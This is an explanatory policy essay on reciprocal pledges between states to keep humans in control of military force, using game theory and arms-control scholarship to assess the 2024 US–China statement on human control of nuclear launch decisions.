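# Reciprocal pledges to keep humans in control of military force

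## Why human approval has a price, and when a rival's pledge could lower it

Human control of military force means that a person, not a machine, decides to use force and can stop it. For most of history there was no alternative. Software can now find targets, rank them and steer a weapon towards them, and a few weapons can do all of this alone. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Decision support is software that gives warnings, ranks targets or recommends actions while a person formally decides.

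Many governments want to keep people in control of military force but worry that this puts them at a disadvantage, because a commander who waits for a person's approval may lose to an enemy who does not wait. One proposed answer is a reciprocal pledge, in which each side promises restraint in view of the other's promise. In November 2024, for example, the presidents of the United States and China both affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Most pledges about human control have no inspections or penalties. Supporters think they can still make restraint safer by giving each side a reason to expect it from the other. Sceptics think states keep such promises only while they would have behaved that way anyway.

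### How much control counts as control

Much of the vocabulary comes from a US policy, Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and later replaced with the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The policy distinguishes weapons by what the operator does. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual target or specific group of targets that an operator has chosen. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon picks its own targets while a person watches and can step in. A fully autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, needs no "further intervention by an operator" to choose and attack its targets, in the wording of DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The 2012 text had "human operator" in that phrase. Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the new text dropped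 "human", but an operator in the new text is still a person.

Academics more often describe human control in terms of a loop. A person in the loop approves each engagement, while a person on the loop supervises and can stop the attack. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), in-the-loop control roughly matches the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category, and on-the-loop control roughly matches its operator-supervised category.

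Policy, rather than engineering, often determines whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous. The US defence company Anduril sells a drone, the Altius, that can recognise and track targets and fly a whole mission by itself. Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still makes the final decision to attack or abort. Just Security notes that a weapon capable of autonomy therefore operates as a semi-autonomous one, by design and by standing procedure. A commander could lift that restraint by changing the procedure, with no visible change to the drone.

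The timing of approval also matters. In June 2025 Ukrainian operators used quadcopter drones to attack airfields deep inside Russia. They picked the final target groups on their screens, but each drone could correct its course after losing the pilot's signal, use onboard computer vision to identify and rank targets, and detonate on impact. Just Security describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the original approval still covers each tank, because the Pentagon has never specified how narrowly an operator must define a "specific target group".

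The general standard does not settle it either. US policy is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase with no agreed definition. The US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on where and how a weapon operates. "Meaningful human control", which many campaigners and diplomats prefer, is no more exact. Two governments can therefore promise human control in the same words and mean different things.

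Even a firm rule that a person must approve every strike may secure little human control. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses made this point about decision support at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026. They argued that as AI takes a larger part in finding and recommending targets, people have less time to intervene. Giving an officer more time to review a machine's recommendation tends to add both delay and judgment. An officer who has ten seconds adds almost none of either, and one who has ten minutes adds more of both. A state therefore gives up little military speed by making a pledge that any click on a screen would satisfy.

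### One leader's decision and a distributed human veto

Decisions to use force also differ in how many people must take part. In a distributed human veto, several people must act or consent before a state uses force, so any of them can refuse.

Suppose a head of government orders an air strike. In a conventional air force, planners, intelligence officers, ground crews and pilots must all act before a bomb falls. Any of them can query the order, and some may refuse it. They may not think of themselves as holding a veto, and military law obliges them to obey lawful orders, but an order that nobody carries out fails. Now suppose software does the planning and uncrewed aircraft do the flying. There is still human control in the ordinary sense, because the head of government decides and can call off the strike, but the people who could have refused are no longer involved.

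A pledge of "human control" may protect only the leader's decision, or it may also protect the ability of people down the chain of command to refuse an order. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is compatible with either arrangement, and so is the language of the current US administration. According to The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, public trust in the armed forces depends on an unbroken chain of command, which it defines as the succession of individuals through whom authority passes to achieve a lawful objective. Orders pass down such a chain, but the memorandum does not address whether the people along it have any real chance to refuse them.

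The memorandum explicitly directs agencies to make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system on which US forces depend. The order followed a public dispute in February 2026 between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, partly over the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. The rule has an obvious military reason, since a supplier that can switch off a weapon in wartime is a weakness, but it also removes one point at which someone outside the military could refuse.

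Giving many people a veto has greater drawbacks for a government than requiring only its leader's approval, because each additional person takes time and may refuse when the leader thinks refusal is a mistake. A government that fears being slow will therefore give up the wider veto before it gives up the leader's decision, and a pledge that covers only the leader's decision does not prevent this.

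### The argument from competition

The case against insisting on human approval has three steps, each partly true but dependent on conditions that advocates tend to leave out. The steps are that machines act faster than people can approve, that the slower of two otherwise similar forces loses, and that a state whose rival automates must therefore automate too, even if it would prefer not to.

Speed matters most when an attack leaves no time for a decision, and the Pentagon exempted that case from the start. Its 2012 directive allowed human-supervised autonomous weapons to intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks" on crewed bases, ships and vehicles, provided that the weapons did not select people as targets. According to the trade publication Breaking Defense, the 2023 revision also dropped the senior-level review for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, if an operator supervises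 them and they fire only at equipment. Missile defence is the strongest example of the need for machine speed, but it is a poor argument against human approval elsewhere because approval of each shot was never the rule for missile defence.

Outside missile defence, the value of speed depends on the surroundings. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a firefight in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, in August 2009, when he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos draws a lesson about judgment rather than speed. He thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have prevented the mistake, but he wants it to inform the decision, not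 make it. In his view, autonomy may suit high altitude, open ocean and structured airspace, where there is little clutter and few civilians, whereas in a ruined street a crouching child could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb.

Ramos also argues that more data and computing power will never close this gap. AI systems have improved too quickly for a government to base a policy on that much bigger claim. The narrower point, that shooting faster helps less when the hard part is knowing who is in view, does not depend on it.

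In other settings, lost contact is a larger problem than slowness. Approval needs a working radio link between weapon and operator, which an enemy can jam. In February 2025 Russia fielded the V2U, a loitering munition that Ukrainian intelligence described as autonomous. It reportedly keeps finding and attacking targets where radio control is impossible. A military that requires approval loses the use of its weapon each time the link fails. The 2012 directive accepted that loss for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. If such a weapon lost communications, it was not to choose targets that an authorised operator had not already selected.

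The claim that the slower side loses is the weakest step in the argument, because it treats speed as the whole of military strength. Fast systems can also make mistakes quickly, and an enemy can try to cause them. In a June 2026 letter about Directive 3000.09, US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon was balancing rapid adoption against foreign manipulation designed to produce friendly fire or civilian deaths. He also asked whether adversaries might exploit accidents with autonomous weapons to deprive the United States of bases and overflight rights in allied countries. His questions are not evidence that any of this has happened, but they identify harms that the side that automates could suffer.

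The harm a state suffers from being slower also depends on how much damage it can absorb. The political scientist Jervis (1978) argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that states which cannot be destroyed by a surprise attack "need not act at the first, and ambiguous, sign of menace" and can wait to see what the other side does. His example is the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, in which opponents of a crash programme thought the US margin of safety was wide enough for the country to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought such a lead would mean near-certain catastrophe. Much of the present debate about automation is likewise a disagreement about how much harm coming second would do.

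The 2026 memorandum is a nearly pure example of the last step, matching the rival. In it, the White House states that competitors have gone on deploying AI and autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", and gives this as part of the reason to remove barriers to American adoption. But the stated aim goes beyond keeping up, to "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". The memorandum therefore contains two motives. A government that only wants to avoid falling behind might accept mutual restraint, but one that wants a lasting lead has less reason to.

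A state does not have to match a rival's automation. Enemy drones that need no radio link give it a reason to buy interceptors and better cover, but a reason to drop its own human approval step only if keeping that step would lose the fight.

The argument for automation also compares "only they automate" with "we both automate" and leaves out the option that neither side does, which reciprocal pledges are meant to restore. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 with the same gap. It considered whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the Persian–Afghan border, where Russia might build one too. The officer who wrote it reasoned that Britain would gain if only Britain built, and would be much worse off if only Russia did. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and both would have wasted their money. He concluded that Britain should build. As Jervis observes, he never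 considered the outcome in which neither side built, and the omission tilted the whole analysis.

### What kinds of restraint there are

The idea that enemies might do this deliberately took hold among American strategists around 1960, and Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin built their book *Strategy and Arms Control* on it. Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, quotes their definition, in which the essential feature of arms control is "the recognition of the common interest" between potential enemies in their own military arrangements. It was already accepted that Washington and Moscow might agree about trade or fishing. Schelling and Halperin meant that the two also shared interests in how they prepared to fight each other, because both could lose the same war.

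The economist Schelling (2005) added in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, that the shared interest "does not depend on trust and good faith". He thought open distrust might even help, since it forces each side to be clear about why the other would want to comply.

States can act on such an interest in several ways, which discussions of military AI often confuse. Unilateral restraint is a limit that a state keeps on its own forces whether or not its rivals do the same. Directive 3000.09 is an example, and a later administration can rewrite it without consulting anyone. A political commitment is a public promise between states that is not legally binding. A treaty binds its parties in international law, usually after ratification at home. A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a hotline or notification, that reduces misreading without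 limiting weapons. The direct communications link that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 is an example, since neither side gave up any missiles for it.

The word "reciprocal" describes the reason for a promise, not its legal form. Treaties, political commitments and unwritten restraint can all be reciprocal. Schelling's example was the suspension of nuclear tests then in force between the United States and the Soviet Union, which had no signed agreement and no right of inspection. Each side held back partly because it expected that if it resumed testing, the other would too. He called this expectation "the main sanction of an arms-control agreement" and thought it worked in much the same way with or without a document.

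No world government enforces treaties between great powers, so a state that catches its rival cheating on a treaty has much the same options as if the rival had broken a political promise. It can protest, penalize it or stop complying. A treaty does make leaving slower and more embarrassing, and it can turn a policy into domestic law. How far either kind of promise can reassure the other side also depends on verification and enforcement. Verification is how one side finds out whether the other is keeping its promise, and enforcement is the consequences when a breach is found, whether penalties or the other side's withdrawal.

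### A worked example

Suppose two rival states each choose whether to keep a human approval step or automate it, and each would prefer that both keep it. The table gives the payoffs to one state, and the other faces the same choice. The numbers are illustrative and do not measure any real state's interests, but they show when a promise could matter.

| | Rival keeps human approval | Rival automates |
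|---|---|---|
| State keeps human approval | 10 | 0 |
| State automates | 8 or 12 | 4 |

If the payoff for automating alone is 8, getting ahead of a restrained rival is worth less than mutual restraint, which has a payoff of 10. This may be because of the accidents and new arms race that would follow. A state that was sure its rival was restrained would then choose restraint, but if it were sure its rival had automated, it would automate too, for a payoff of 4 instead of 0. This is an assurance problem, in which each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained and automates only out of fear that the other will. Jervis illustrates this with Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters who cooperate all eat well, but any of them may chase a rabbit if he doubts that the others will stay at their posts.

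In practice the state is sure of neither, so let p be the probability that it gives to the rival's being restrained. Keeping human approval brings 10 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which comes to 10p. Automating brings 8 with probability p and 4 with probability 1 − p, which comes to 4 + 4p. Restraint is the better choice when

10p > 4 + 4p, that is, when p > 2/3.

A pledge that nothing enforces can still change a state's choice by changing what it believes about its rival. Suppose the state initially thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival will be restrained (p = 0.5). Restraint is then worth 5 and automation 6, so the state automates. If the rival's promise raises p to 0.7, restraint is worth 7 and automation 6.8, so the state chooses restraint, even though the weapons are the same.

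If the payoff for automating alone is 12, exploiting a restrained rival is worth more than mutual restraint. Automating is then worth 12p + 4(1 − p), or 4 + 8p, and 10p exceeds that only if p is greater than 2, which is impossible for a probability. Even a state certain of its rival's restraint does better by automating. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides prefer mutual restraint to mutual automation, but each does better by automating whatever the other does, so a promise alone does not change either side's best choice.

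A penalty can turn one situation into the other. If a state expects to lose 4 for breaking its promise while its rival keeps its own, automating alone is worth 12 − 4 = 8, and the threshold of two-thirds returns. The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance that someone detects the breach and acts on it, so if that chance is one-half, the penalty itself has to be 8. An expected penalty of 2 or less does not change the situation, because automating alone would still be worth at least as much as mutual restraint.

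Two states that face the same choice repeatedly can penalize cheating without a court or sanctions, because each can respond by ending its own restraint. A cheat gains 2 once, by receiving 12 instead of 10, then loses 6 in every later round, when both automate and each receives 4. Let w be the weight a government gives to the next round relative to the present one. Cheating brings no net gain if 6w/(1 − w) is at least 2, which means that w must be at least one quarter. A government that expects the rivalry to last can easily meet this condition, though if the breach stays hidden for a second round, w must be at least one half. The threat of punishment fails altogether if cheating once could decide a war, because no later rounds would follow. Leaders who think the first country to automate its forces will win outright are therefore playing a one-round game, even if they have signed a pledge.

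### What moves the threshold

Jervis lists changes that make cooperation more likely in either game, and in the assurance game each corresponds to a change in the arithmetic. The threshold for p is the loss from being the only restrained side (4 − 0), divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from staying restrained when the rival does (10 − 8). This gives 4/(4 + 2), or two-thirds. The threshold falls to one half if mutual restraint is worth 12 instead of 10, if automating alone is worth 6 instead of 8, if both automating is worth 2 instead of 4, or if being the only restrained side is worth 2 instead of 0.

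A state can bring about that last change by itself. Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited drives rivals apart more than anything else. A state whose forces can absorb a fast first strike and still fight loses less if its rival lied, so it can believe the rival on weaker evidence. Schelling recommended nuclear forces of this kind, "peculiarly good at waiting out crises" and under no pressure to react to a warning. He thought the policy was worth following alone and more valuable if the enemy followed it too, since each side's quick-reacting weapons give the other a motive to build its own. For human control, this suggests spending on resilience (hardened bases, dispersed forces, spare communications) before or alongside any pledge, because a resilient force has more time to wait for human approval.

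The game changes if two automated forces might set off a war that neither government wanted, and this risk makes mutual automation the worst outcome, worse even than being the only restrained side. If automating alone is worth 8, restraint is then the better choice whatever the rival does. If it is worth 12, the states are playing what Jervis calls Chicken. Each wants to be the only one to automate, but would hold back if convinced that the other would automate. A state can then win by declaring early and loudly that its own automation is irreversible, whereas a pledge is meant to encourage restraint.

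A harder problem is getting the rival to believe the promise. A state that intends to automate gets a payoff of 8 if its rival trusts it and stays restrained, but only 4 if the rival is suspicious and automates as well. It therefore has a strong incentive to make the same promise as an honest state. If both would sign, the rival learns very little from the signature alone.

Something else has to distinguish them. Inspection is the obvious candidate, and Jervis thought it could help when each side would cooperate if it expected the other to. It would not remove the fear that a rival now content with restraint might later change leaders or change its mind. Jervis also suggested breaking a large bargain into small ones, so that each side can see how the other behaves before it risks much. Schelling put more weight on conduct. A state can hold back, let the other side see it, and make plain that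 it will continue only as long as the other does the same. *Arms Races and Cooperation*, a study of nineteenth- and twentieth-century rivalries that did not end in war, compares unilateral action, tacit bargaining and negotiation as ways to slow an arms race. It lists deliberate misrepresentation, poor intelligence, misinterpretation and problems of control among the things that can undermine these methods.

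Schelling also thought that informal limits last best when they are simple and rest on differences of kind rather than degree, because both sides can then see where the line is and whether anyone has crossed it. He expected a rule against any use of nuclear weapons to hold better than a rule about their size or targets, and a ban on all tests to hold better than a selective one. "Human control" does badly by this standard. It can mean anything from approving each shot to watching a screen, ready to press stop, and the difference often lies in a procedure that outsiders don't see. "A person decides on every nuclear launch" is much closer to the kind of limit he meant, though it covers a small part of what armed forces are automating.

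No one can know for certain which game the United States, China or Russia is playing, because governments have reasons to disguise their preferences and officials in the same government may hold different ones. Early arms control writers tended to treat the two sides as interchangeable. Jervis, writing as the Soviet system was loosening, thought this overlooked differences between them. If one state is set on expansion, he argued, some cooperation with it is still possible, but sound military policy and sound arms control will more often call for different choices. He also credited the progress of those years more to changes inside the Soviet Union than to clever treaties.

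### Why a kept promise may show very little

One way to judge a rival's pledge is to check whether states keep such promises. Scholars including Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes found that states mostly comply with treaties in general, and that punishment has little to do with it. They attribute breaches mainly to ambiguous wording, lack of capacity, or social and economic change, and they recommend consultation, assistance and openness as the remedy. They also point out that a government that is likely to be caught gains less from cheating, whether or not anyone punishes it.

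Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept most of these findings but reject the conclusion. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the district's orchestras. She counts wrong notes at concerts and finds no more than in a district that made no cuts. But an orchestra with less time to rehearse may choose easier music, so she can learn little from her count unless she allows for the difficulty of the programme. Governments also choose their treaties, and they seldom spend years negotiating rules they expect to break. A high rate of compliance may mean that states keep their word, or that they promise only what they would have done anyway.

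Downs and colleagues propose measuring the depth of cooperation, which is how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. States gain more by cheating on deeper agreements, so those agreements need stronger punishment. In the paper's model of two countries with tariffs of 100 percent, a promise to cut tariffs by 5 percent holds if cheating brings two periods of retaliation. Even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of much more than 37 percent.

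Downs and colleagues read nuclear arms control the same way. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze land-based missile launchers at existing numbers, but the United States was building none and the Soviet Union could finish those it had begun. The second SALT agreement left room for the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Compliance with terms like these is weak evidence of what the parties would have done under stricter ones. The later treaty on strategic arms reduction, START, is a harder case for their argument because it cut warheads by about 40 percent without any provision for enforcement. They reply that by then the Soviet state whose arsenal had set the baseline was disappearing. That may be right, but it makes their thesis hard to refute, since almost any deep agreement between rivals will coincide with some change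 in their relations.

According to Just Security's reading, Directive 3000.09 does not currently authorise the US military to deploy fully autonomous offensive weapons. If that reading is correct, an American promise not to deploy them would require nothing new, and years of perfect compliance would not show that the promise had any effect. The same applies to any government that promises to keep a person in charge of a decision it never meant to give to a machine.

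Yet a pledge's depth can change while its wording stays the same. Downs and colleagues suggest two rough ways to estimate what a state would have done anyway: its position on the day of signing, or the trend it was following. With automation, the two estimates can differ widely. A promise that is easy to keep while the machines are not good enough to tempt anyone may become hard to keep once they are, and by then it is already public. A shallow pledge could therefore still be worth having, but it is untested until one of its parties wants to break it.

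### Three questions for each pledge

What the pledge adds to existing policy depends on what each government was already doing and where it was heading. Judging this means looking at every step from the leader's order to the weapon, because a promise about the top decision may still let governments remove every other human check.

The more a state would lose if the other side cheated, the more confidence it needs in the other side's compliance before it can safely hold back. Losing the element of surprise in a drone skirmish is much less serious than losing the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

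If a government cannot detect a rival's breach of the pledge, it cannot punish the rival or withdraw in response, and it has only the rival's word that it is keeping the pledge.

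## The 2024 US–China statement on nuclear launch decisions

President Joe Biden met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, about two months before Biden left office. According to the White House (2024), they affirmed a need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The whole statement is that one sentence, which comes in a paragraph about AI but does not mention AI itself. The two presidents signed nothing and issued no joint document. Instead, each government published a readout, its own summary of the meeting, and both readouts contain nearly the same sentence.

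### Two readouts

*President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), the main readout from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, uses "stressed" where the White House has "affirmed" in the sentence on the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two versions of the sentence are otherwise identical. More significantly, the main Chinese readout omits the White House's statement that both leaders wanted to weigh the risks of military AI and develop it in "a prudent and responsible manner". About three and a half hours later, a ministry spokesperson published *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which includes it. Beijing therefore accepted the broader language but left it out of its main account, perhaps because it cared less about that part or because someone simply shortened the text.

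The Chinese wording is also slightly ambiguous. In the text published in China, carried by the local newspaper Nanhai Today in *习近平同美国总统拜登在利马举行会晤* (2024), the clause can mean that people should continue to control the decision to use nuclear weapons, or that both sides should stand by a decision that people control their use. The ministry's English translation has the first meaning, but under both meanings a machine may not give the order.

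### Why China accepted this sentence and not a longer one

The idea began in Washington. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a US advisory panel led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, recommended that the main nuclear powers affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, who worked for the commission and then at the White House, suggested in mid-2021 that the United States say so publicly. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 conversation with another former official, he recalls that Pentagon staff found the proposal odd because they didn't see why anyone would hand such a decision to a machine. He thinks it became official policy partly because they had more important things to argue about.

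The United Kingdom promised in June 2022 to keep human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times. A few weeks later, France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted a joint paper, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), to a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In it they promised to keep people in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review, published that October, applied nearly the same words to the president's decisions and extended them to decisions to end nuclear use.

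The United States then pressed China and Russia to make a similar statement. *US official urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control* (Torode, 2024) reports one such appeal, made on 2 May 2024 by Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official. Fox News quoted Dean as saying, "We would never defer a decision on nuclear employment to AI." Pranay Vaddi, then the senior arms control official on the National Security Council, says in the ChinaTalk discussion that the United States tried for a couple of years to persuade China. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* describes months of reported Chinese resistance to any nuclear arms talks. In September 2024 China declined to endorse the outcome of a summit on military AI in Seoul, which repeated the three-power formula.

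Two months later, China accepted the Lima sentence. When reporters asked Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, whether Beijing had changed its position, he told them to ask the Chinese, according to the White House transcript, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). He added only that the leaders had reached no such agreement at their previous summit, in Woodside, California, a year earlier.

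China seems to have accepted the Lima sentence after turning down the Seoul formula partly because the Lima sentence is less demanding. The Seoul formula covered the actions that inform a nuclear decision and the actions that carry it out, while the Lima sentence covers only the decision. Vaddi calls it "a much simpler, less expansive statement" than the American one. The work of Downs and colleagues would lead one to expect China to choose the easier text. Beijing may have had other reasons too, such as dislike of a document that other governments had largely shaped.

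### What American policy already required

The Lima statement required nothing new of the United States, whose own policy was already stricter. In October 2024, a month before the meeting, the Biden administration had also issued a national security memorandum restricting the use of AI in nuclear decisions. In December Congress passed *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, a provision of the annual defence authorisation act under which AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use. The section is a statement of policy that carries no penalty, and it supports using AI in early warning, communications and planning.

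The Trump administration kept the policy. A May 2026 US report, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, commits the US to keeping a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions. The report restated American policy but not the understanding with China.

The table sets out which stages of a nuclear launch fall under human control in each text.

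| Text | Governments | Warning and advice | The decision | Carrying out the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint paper, July 2022 | France, Britain, United States | Yes, if critical | Yes | Yes, if critical |
| Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | United States | Yes, if critical | Yes | Yes, if critical |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | United States, China | No | Yes | No |
| Section 1638, December 2024 | United States | No | Yes | Yes |
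| Report to treaty conference, May 2026 | United States | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### What the words cover

The Lima statement is worded more cautiously than the 2022 one, in which the three Western powers wrote that they "will maintain" human control. In Lima the presidents affirmed a need to maintain it, which is a shared opinion about what ought to happen and only by implication a promise about their own forces. "Maintain" also implies that people are already in control, so neither side had to change anything.

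Neither government defined "human control". *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2025) notes that states broadly agree on the principle but have yet to specify which actions must stay under human oversight. The Lima statement calls for human control only over "the decision to use" nuclear weapons. A military can put forces on alert, choose targets, plan strikes and estimate the damage without deciding to use a weapon.

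The Lima sentence also does not say whether humans must make every decision to use nuclear weapons or only the first. Vaddi imagines a president approving one attack option, after which autonomous systems already in the region find and strike the targets without further approval. A person would have decided to use nuclear weapons, but only once. He says no American nuclear delivery system works this way now, but planners might see advantages in it in thirty years. McGuire would require human control over the first use, but expects that once a nuclear war has started, commanders and possibly AI will make many of the later choices.

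The statement covers only nuclear weapons, not conventional attacks that could cause a nuclear war. Christopher Ford, who ran arms control policy at the State Department during the first Trump administration, thinks this gap is the more dangerous one. His *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (2026) explains that software that picks targets to win a conventional war might recommend hitting command posts that also control the enemy's nuclear forces. The enemy could conclude that a nuclear attack was beginning. No one would have broken the Lima understanding by that point, and a human could then decide to launch.

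The statement also does not specify how many people must agree to a launch, so an order from one leader satisfies it. In the United States, the president alone makes the decision. In China, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), the "Chairman Responsibility System" reserves launch authority for the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who is Xi.

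So far, a launch has also required people further down the chain of command to act, which gives them a limited, distributed human veto. McGuire says that American crews train extensively to carry out a presidential order and that the government is highly confident they would. The crews mainly guard against an order or warning that is not genuine. Either country could replace its crews with software and still comply with the Lima statement. Section 1638 goes further, because it requires human action in executing the order, and Vaddi reads it as covering commanders in the field as well as the president.

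### Warnings and recommendations

Militaries are most interested in AI for the stages before a launch decision. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024), a study of the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain, found that all five saw value in using it to detect threats early and support decisions. They also endorsed keeping humans in the loop, though the study could not establish how far they agreed on what that meant. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* describes a US nuclear command network of more than 200 components that already uses simpler forms of AI in areas such as early-warning sensors. In March 2026, the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, said AI and machine learning are "now integral" to the command's mission. Kimball (2026) quotes the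 remark with alarm in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*.

McGuire rejects the slogan "no AI in NC3" (nuclear command, control and communications). He expects AI to bring large benefits in warning and detection, and wants to reserve only the launch decision for humans. But the person deciding depends on what the warning system reports. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes the worst case, in which software reports an attack that is not happening and a human, fully in control, orders retaliation. The short time available makes this problem worse. AI Frontiers estimates that leaders have traditionally had roughly 15 to 30 minutes to check a warning and choose a response, and expects manoeuvring hypersonic weapons, which sensors detect later, to cut this to less than 10 minutes.

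Ford raises the related danger that overloaded staff will stop exercising judgment. He cites press reports about two systems for conventional war. Operators of Lavender, an Israeli system for generating targets in Gaza, reportedly sometimes approved its suggestions without question. A user of the American targeting system Maven could reportedly sign off on 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds, compared with 30 an hour without it. Ford says he cannot tell from outside whether these operators had stopped exercising judgment or just become better at their jobs.

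Ford also makes the best argument on the other side, that software could add to human control. An American president facing a nuclear warning today has a short menu of prepared attack options and almost no ability to change them in a few minutes. A good decision-support tool might let the president spare particular targets or see how many civilians each option would kill. Ford is comparing such a tool with what a president has now, not with a room full of experts and a day to think. Whether it would add to human control depends on its design and on how much time is left after it produces its answer. The three-power formula, unlike the Lima sentence, covers the actions that inform a decision, so it gives governments a basis for arguing about such tools.

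### Why a state might automate its retaliation

Officials and scholars mostly doubt that any government wants to let a machine start a nuclear war, but at least one government has built a system intended to let a machine launch a retaliatory strike.

Nuclear deterrence depends on the enemy believing that a first strike will bring retaliation. An enemy with fast, accurate missiles might try to prevent retaliation with a decapitation strike, which kills the few people who can order a launch or cuts their links to the missile crews. To counter this threat, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, better known in English as Dead Hand. According to Ford, it was apparently designed to launch the remaining Soviet arsenal if sensors confirmed nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and the system had lost contact with the General Staff. In other accounts, a small duty crew in a protected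 bunker had to take the last step. If so, a person would still have been involved, though not the head of government. Ford believes Russia still keeps Perimeter in service.

An automatic retaliation system can make a leader less likely to launch in haste. Suppose a leader receives a warning of a nuclear strike and thinks there is a 60 percent chance that it is real. If he waits and it is real, there is an 80 percent chance that the strike will destroy his ability to retaliate. If he launches and it is false, he has started a nuclear war by mistake. If he considers those two outcomes equally bad, he launches, because the risk of waiting is 0.6 × 0.8, or 48 percent, and the risk of launching is 40 percent. If automatic retaliation cuts the 80 percent to 20 percent, the risk of waiting falls to 12 percent, and he waits. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning would appeal to any government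 that fears a disarming attack.

A fault in an automated retaliation system could kill millions of people when nobody may be left to stop it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US foundation, concludes in *Assessing and managing the benefits and risks of artificial intelligence* that states should avoid using AI for automated retaliation. Resilient forces and a clear line of succession are safer ways to lower the 80 percent figure. McGuire says the United States has planned extensively for a strike that kills its leaders, and so would gain little from automation.

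He explains the Soviet choice differently. He thinks Moscow turned to automation because it doubted that its own people would carry out the order, not because it saw automation as a strategic advantage. If he is right, Perimeter was attractive partly because it removed the ability of many individuals to block a launch, and any government unsure of its officers' loyalty might be drawn to such a system for the same reason.

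China has some reason to worry about a disarming strike. AI Frontiers puts its arsenal at about 600 warheads, against 3,700 for the United States, and Washington has announced a large expansion of missile defences, which could stop some of the Chinese missiles that survived an American attack. AI may worry both sides further by making missile submarines easier to find. McGuire doubts that vessels so large can stay hidden over the next five to ten years, while Vaddi thinks that danger is not close. There is no public evidence that China is building an automatic retaliation system. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from the Chinese armed forces, none of which sought AI for nuclear decisions. This is some evidence of Chinese intentions, but the most secret projects would be the least likely to appear in published requests.

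The Lima statement does little to ease a state's fear of a disarming strike, because the state fears the attack itself, whether or not a person orders it. It is also unclear whether the statement rules out a system like Perimeter. A leader could claim to have made the launch decision by switching the system on, but human control includes being able to stop the launch, which a dead leader cannot do. Neither the United States nor China has said which view it takes.

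### What the statement is worth

Sullivan made the case for the statement that day, telling reporters that "you need to start somewhere". He called it the first time the two countries had said this, and NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear* (2024) reported that China had never said this on its own either. Sullivan did not think either country was about to give AI control of its nuclear weapons, but he saw a longer-term risk that two nuclear powers with advanced AI would be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. McGuire adds that China rarely comments on nuclear policy, so even one sentence has some value as a precedent.

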